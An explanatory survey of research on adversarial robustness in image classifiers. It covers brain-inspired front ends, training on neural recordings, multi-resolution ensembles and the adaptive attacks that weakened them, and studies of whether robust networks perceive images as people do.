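Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, whereas people recognise objects mainly by shape. To counter this, they created Stylized ImageNet by repainting each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label but shape still does.

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on Stylized ImageNet and on images with noise designed to cause errors. It classified 52.6% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 38.8% for a standard ResNet-50. Under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of at most 1/255, however, its accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 16.4% for the standard network. The combined training therefore gave almost no protection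 against an attacker, though the added noise makes it hard to isolate the effect of texture.

People recognise objects mostly from a narrow band of spatial frequencies, which correspond to medium-width stripes in an image, so a network that relied on the same band might be expected to resist attack. To test this, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, altered 30% or 50% of the training images so that only a chosen band kept its structure. They shifted the stripes outside that band at random, which leaves their strength unchanged but destroys the shapes they form.

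Training on the human band made networks less robust to PGD than ordinary training did, and altering more images reduced their robustness further. Training on lower frequencies helped slightly at best. To check that the alteration had worked, Shao and colleagues measured which frequencies successful attacks changed most. They found that the networks had come to depend more on the human band, so the models had taken in correct knowledge about human vision and become less robust as a result.

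### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

A designer can also build the knowledge into the network. Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of several image classifiers with a fixed, three-stage model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see.

1. A bank of filters responds to stripes of particular widths and angles. Their settings are random draws from distributions that neuroscientists measured in monkeys.
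2. Half the channels keep only positive responses, like the "simple" cells of V1. The other half, like its "complex" cells, measure how strong a stripe pattern is regardless of its exact position.
3. Each response receives random noise with a variance equal to its size, because real neurons fire at similarly irregular rates.

The remaining layers receive standard training. The table compares three ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The attack column averages results across PGD attacks in three norms, again with ℓ∞ budgets of at most 1/255.

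| Network | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The front end nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less clean accuracy. But the match with real neurons seems to matter less than the noise. When Dapello and colleagues drew the filter settings evenly from the biological range instead of from the measured distributions, accuracy under attack stayed the same within the margin of error. When they removed the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, which was most of the gain. Noise isn't enough by itself, though, since adding it to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the improvement.

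Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, using a small convolutional network behind the front end. They also replaced the V1 model with a wavelet transform (a standard method for splitting an image into patterns of different sizes) followed by plain random noise.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
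|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| Wavelets and noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but both noisy networks score higher under it than under PGD, probably because their randomness interfered with the attack. The lower figure in each row is therefore the better estimate of robustness. By this estimate, the V1 front end kept 9.5% accuracy at a realistic attack budget, and a design that uses no monkey data kept two and a half times as much. The different dataset and small network may explain some of the drop from the 2020 results, but Su and Kempe attribute the earlier favourable comparison to its use of weak attacks.

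Later work on this design has shifted its focus towards robustness to ordinary image corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of visual processing before signals reach the cortex. Its V1 networks for Tiny ImageNet omit the noise that had been the main protection against attacks.

### Training on recordings from the brain

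Instead of designing a layer to resemble the brain, researchers can train a network to respond to images as a brain does. One early method, which *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* describes, compares pairs of images. Let S_ij be the cosine similarity between the responses to images i and j. The loss can then take the form

$$L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}-S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

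Researchers have trained networks to represent two images similarly when a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) responds similarly to them. With this method, nobody has to name the features that make the images similar. The resulting networks resisted random noise and adversarial attacks better than standard ones.

It is less clear whether the knowledge in the recordings causes the improvement. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that, in earlier studies, replacing V1 recordings with random numbers that had similar statistics gave comparable improvements. Any extra training target may discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely.

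Recordings from later stages of visual processing look more promising. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition, to train a network. This training made the network more robust to attack and its behaviour more like that of people. It also improved the network's predictions of responses to new images in an animal whose recordings were not used in training.

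Jain and colleagues extended this to three areas at once, with recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 (an intermediate area) and 168 sites in IT. They tested a small network on CIFAR-100 images with 19 kinds of corruption. Their best loss function reliably improved performance on four of the 19, another loss function did so on two, and the method that earlier studies had favoured did so on none. They did not test adversarial attacks, and the network's clean accuracy was only about 45%, so the study provides little evidence about attacks on strong classifiers.

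The best evidence that the content of recordings matters comes from Shao and colleagues, who studied networks trained to match human brain activity in seven visual areas. Networks that matched later areas resisted PGD attacks better than those that matched V1. Training on random signals or on recordings paired with the wrong images did not give the same benefit, which is hard to explain if any extra training target would improve robustness equally.

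We still don't know what the networks learned from the recordings. The more robust networks relied more on the frequency band that people use, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the models. But training directly on that band had reduced robustness, so the shift in frequencies is probably a side effect of learning something else.

### Showing the network several resolutions at once

People see an object from many distances and with constantly moving eyes, whereas a classifier is usually given one sharp, still image. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) imitate human viewing in a network's input. They copy each CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge the copies to the same size, shift them slightly, and add noise and small changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies together.

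They also use the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer see a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly see a dog. They therefore train a small classifier on each layer and combine the answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
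2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or a fixed rank such as the third highest, and predict the class with the highest result.

For example, suppose two layers give "dog" and "car" scores of (2, 0) and (3, 0), while an attacker has pushed a third layer's scores to (0, 20). The average scores are 1.7 for "dog" and 6.7 for "car", so averaging would select "car". After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). The second step changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the network still outputs "dog".

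Combining three such networks gave 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. The attack was a version of AutoAttack for models that use randomness. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, above the best published results of the time. The networks also seemed to use the right features, since changing a blank image along their gradients produced recognisable pictures of the target class.

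### What remained after stronger attacks

A standard set of attacks can fail against a defence it was not made for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which an attacker tailors to a particular defence, and describes tests without them as "of very limited utility".

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, built such an attack. The first version of their report put robust accuracy near zero, but the attack code contained an error. It ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and, in each round, measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit.

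Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and joined with another group that had been testing the same defence. They trained networks with the published code and strengthened their attack in stages, using 100 test images:

| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
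| Same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in measured robustness on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax. CrossMax picks out individual layers' scores, so its gradient is a poor guide to the changes that would fool the whole network. Perturbations made for the averaging copy also fooled the original. Most of the measured robustness had therefore come from attacks failing to find effective perturbations, not from better features.

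The design did keep some robustness. A standard network's accuracy falls to about 0% at this budget, and the 13.6% that remained on CIFAR-100 can't be luck, because guessing gives 1%. Fort reported a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the design. Zhang and colleagues did not test the three-network combinations or the adversarially trained versions, whose code was not public, so the figures of 78% and 51% are still based only on AutoAttack.

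Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the network's wrong answer, such as "road" for a house. This is weak evidence because it involved only two images and a restricted choice, but other researchers have also found invalid images within this budget. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their perturbations were recognisable, including one that turned a cat into a dog.

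### Brittle patterns that nobody thought to exclude

Each of these methods turns an idea about the right features into a condition that a network can meet without becoming robust. The multi-resolution networks had readable gradients but failed on most attacked images. Shao and colleagues' networks relied on the frequencies that people use but became easier to fool.

The constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows how complete a list of forbidden features would have to be. It has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 brittle ones. Suppose people identify and remove some of the brittle features, and training finds the most accurate rule for the remaining features. The attacker again changes every number by up to 0.06.

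| Brittle features removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 97.9% | 28.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| All | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Removing nine in ten of the non-robust features still leaves a thousand, and training uses them even though they raise clean accuracy by less than a point. They lower accuracy under attack by 26 points. Nobody can count the non-robust features in a photograph, let alone identify nine in ten of them.

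Masks and texture changes are most exposed to this problem, because they rule out only the places or cues that someone thought of. A fixed front end has a similar weakness, since later layers can use any brittle pattern that passes through it.

Brain recordings don't require a list of features, because they reflect whatever the animal's visual system responds to, whether or not anyone has named it. But they cover only a few hundred recording sites and a few thousand images, so a network can still represent many other features.

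The loss that Ganz and colleagues use also penalizes sensitivity to patterns that nobody has identified. If a network becomes sensitive to a faint pattern, its gradient turns away from the target direction and the loss rises. But the loss depends on gradients only at the training images, and an attacker can exploit the network's behavior slightly away from those images.

Adversarial training gives the most direct protection, because its search can find damaging patterns that nobody has named. It covers only changes within the budget, so a second source of knowledge can help. Ganz and colleagues added their gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, robust accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Robust accuracy rose more against ℓ2 attacks, which the network had not trained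 on, from 57.4% to 62.7%.

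## Do human-like models resist attack, and do robust models see as people do?

If adversarial examples exploit patterns that people ignore, then a model that processes images as people do should be hard to attack, and a model made robust by training should respond to images more as people do. Either prediction could be true without the other, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

### Does resemblance to biological vision predict robustness?

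Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 ImageNet classifiers on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library that scores how closely a model matches biological vision. The neural benchmarks compare a model's internal responses with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and the behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's. The engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on difficult images, such as ones with reduced contrast. They then ran AutoAttack on every model at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, the largest of which is a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet.

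They averaged each model's scores within each group and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average explained:

| Benchmarks | Largest share of variation explained | Budgets with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

A share of 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so the averages predict robustness poorly. Many individual behavioural benchmarks even correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. The neural result fits *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which compared several measures of generalisation and found that only adversarial robustness predicted how well a model matched neural responses to naturalistic images.

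A few individual benchmarks had much stronger correlations than the averages did, and the six with the strongest positive correlations all concerned texture. Some measure how well a model predicts the responses of early visual areas to textures. Others measure how often a model classifies by shape when a picture's shape suggests one object and its texture another. Among 318 correlations, some would look strong by chance, but chance is less likely to explain all six because they share a theme.

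These results show that picking the model with the highest average score for human likeness is not a reliable way to get a robust one. They cannot show how adding a human prior affects a model's robustness, because the 118 models also differ in architecture, size and training data. For example, the sample includes several adversarially trained networks. If adversarial training encourages a network to use shape, those networks alone could produce much of the correlation between shape preference and robustness. Training a network specifically to use shape seems to help little, since the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet and noisy images gained almost no protection against attack.

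The sample also leaves out seven networks with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as training one network on real brain recordings and another on mismatched ones, are better evidence about the effect of adding a prior.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

The correlations may also be weak because the benchmarks don't distinguish well enough between models. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, note that hundreds of very different models predict responses in high-level visual cortex about equally well. They devised a harder test of whether images designed using a model can control a neuron's response.

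Prince and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of a macaque while it looked at photographs, and fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained (robust) one to the responses. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, intended to move a recording site's activity gradually from low to high. The correlation between intended and actual activity, averaged over five sites, was 0.855 with the robust network's images and 0.470 with the standard network's. In a second monkey, it was 0.711 with the robust network's images and 0.308 with the standard network's.

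Each site's activity is a single number, and many combinations of features can predict it for ordinary photographs because those features occur together. Changing an image based on one network's features separates them. The standard network had apparently relied partly on features that only occur alongside the ones that drive the neuron. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, which draws on a larger comparison by the same group, networks that fail to control neural activity tend to add fine detail to images that has little effect on neurons.

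The advantage of robust networks extends across architectures and to hearing as well as vision. Wang (2025), in an abstract for the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that, of ten networks tested on five macaques, adversarially trained versions of a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons most consistently. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, created sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses. When people listened to these sounds during brain scans, the robust network predicted their responses better in every auditory region tested. Tests with natural sounds showed no difference between the two networks.

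### How robust are the neurons themselves?

Single neurons in IT cortex are easy to attack. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 as a stand-in for 21 recording sites in macaque IT cortex. Each day they computed perturbations on the network, showed the perturbed images to the monkey, and retrained the network on the responses.

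After six days, the neural sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity could be higher, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them. On average, an ℓ2 perturbation slightly larger than 2.5 made a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred one. For comparison, changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73.

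*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. The researchers chose a pattern of activity in advance and used a robust network to find perturbations that would produce it. The perturbations shifted activity in the chosen direction by 2.7 times its normal standard deviation, about 2.6 times the shift in other directions. The network had predicted larger effects and fewer side effects, so it is still an imperfect model of the brain.

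The researchers could barely see many of these perturbations, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived. If perception stays the same while the responses of single neurons change this much, its stability must come partly from how the brain combines the responses of many neurons. In that case, a network that copied the responses of individual IT neurons might not be as robust as human perception.

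### Changing what people see

Researchers can also use robust networks to find image changes that alter human perception. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD to perturb photographs of nine kinds of animal. They computed the perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 and on versions adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine labels.

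Perturbations computed on the network trained with a budget of 3 affected people most. When the attack had a budget of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When that attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations computed on the standard network hardly affected people. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not work either.

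These perturbations are visible. A budget of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an image, changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255. But that is small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising an object, so the robust network had found some of the rare directions of change that affect human recognition. The match with human vision was incomplete, because people needed a perturbation about twice as large to make as many errors as a separately trained robust network.

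A robust network can also make images easier for people to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) found that people made fewer mistakes on images when a robust network gave the correct class a high score, and that changing the pixels to raise this score improved people's accuracy. They used both findings to teach beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and colon tissue, starting with easy, strongly enhanced images and moving on to harder, less altered ones.

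On new, unmodified images, these learners' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of learners who had trained on ordinary images in random order. If the ordinary group scored 20 points above chance, these learners would score about 27 to 34 points above it. Part of the gain may come from seeing easy images first rather than from the enhanced features.

### Straighter paths through a video

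The experiments so far used still images, but human vision also handles change over time in a characteristic way. Each frame of a video is a point in the space of possible images, and the path through those points is usually very crooked. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that this path is straighter in human perception than in the pixels, which may make it easier to predict what comes next.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, tested whether networks straighten videos too. Let x_t be a network's internal response to frame t. The curvature at that frame is the angle between one step along the path and the next:

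$$v_t=x_t-x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

If the responses to three frames are (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle is 0°. If the third is (1,1) instead, the angle is 90°. Harrington and colleagues averaged the angles over each of twelve short videos and compared the result with the curvature of the pixels.

Standard image classifiers made the path more crooked than it was in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier produced a straighter path than its standard counterpart, and most made it straighter than it was in the pixels. Among CIFAR-10 networks, those that straightened the path more also resisted attack better. Networks designed to cope with blur, noise and similar corruptions did not straighten the path, so not every kind of robustness has this effect.

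Straightening also depends on the task. Networks that outline the objects in a picture increased the curvature even after adversarial training, probably because their output has to follow every movement. Straightness is weak evidence that a network recognises the same things as people do, since a fixed bank of filters modelled on early vision straightens videos too and cannot recognise any object.

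### Images that split robust classifiers

The strongest evidence against human-like vision in robust networks comes from images on which such networks disagree. Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair, they searched for images that one classifier confidently assigned to class A and the other to class B. The search minimised

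$$-\log f_1(A\,|\,x)-\log f_2(B\,|\,x)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give. This loss is close to zero only if both classifiers are nearly certain of their different answers.

A search over pixels often produces images in which people see no object. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched over the 130 numbers that controlled BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. They used an evolutionary method, which generates a batch of images, keeps those on which the classifiers disagree most, and generates similar ones. The method does not use gradients, so misleading gradients could not affect it.

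The eight classes were easy to tell apart and included lions, golden retrievers, container ships and race cars. The experiment used 1,008 images, the three most divisive for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgments. People chose between the two classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

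| Prediction of one person's choice | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers | Built to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers | Built to split two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust models | All | 60.7% to 73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| Another person's choice | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | Built to split a given classifier | 85.0% to 86.8% |

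The result in the first row is not due to unclear images. When people said they were certain, the classifiers still matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority judgment of other people matched about 93%. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, each classifier's agreement with them was near chance.

A finer measure used confidence as well as choice. On a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10. The other two classifiers' scores were indistinguishable from zero.

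### How far do these images represent ordinary ones?

The experiment's design forces the four scores in the first row to average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are as a group. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person's choice always matches exactly one of them.

The design did allow a classifier to score well above 50%, though. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with realistic variation between individuals, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. The scores near 50% for real people therefore mean that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the other three.

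The 50% cannot be read as an error rate on ordinary photographs. Suppose two classifiers each choose the wrong one of two labels on 1% of photographs, independently of each other. They disagree on about 2% of photographs, and each is right on half of those. Someone who tested them only on the disagreements would measure each one's accuracy at 50%, no better than chance, even though each is right on 99% of all photographs. The images in the study are even less typical, because a search created them and kept those that produced the most disagreement.

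The 17 further models give a fairer comparison, since nobody chose the images to fool them. On average, they matched a person's choice 14 percentage points less often than another person did. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share a single non-human way of seeing. But these models learned from the same photographs as the four classifiers, by similar methods, and may have the same weaknesses. The search also looked for disagreement between networks, not between people, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have weaknesses this method would not reveal.

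Robust accuracy, which ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% across the 17 models, also had no significant relation to agreement with people, though a sample of 17 could miss a moderate one. The study included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. Earlier work with small images suggests that it does. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) created images that standard and robust networks classified differently, and people's judgments tended to match those of the robust networks.

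The results on perception and on disagreement are compatible because they test different things. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed that many changes that alter a robust network's answer also alter people's answers, but the network and people may still place the boundary between two classes differently. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated images could lie farther away. Even the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues measured assigned each class a set of images far more varied than real photographs.

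The norm used in adversarial training may also matter. The networks that changed people's perception were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were significantly less effective. All the models in the study of disagreement were trained for the ℓ∞ benchmark. Repeating that study with ℓ2-trained networks, and with standard ones for comparison, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of norm.
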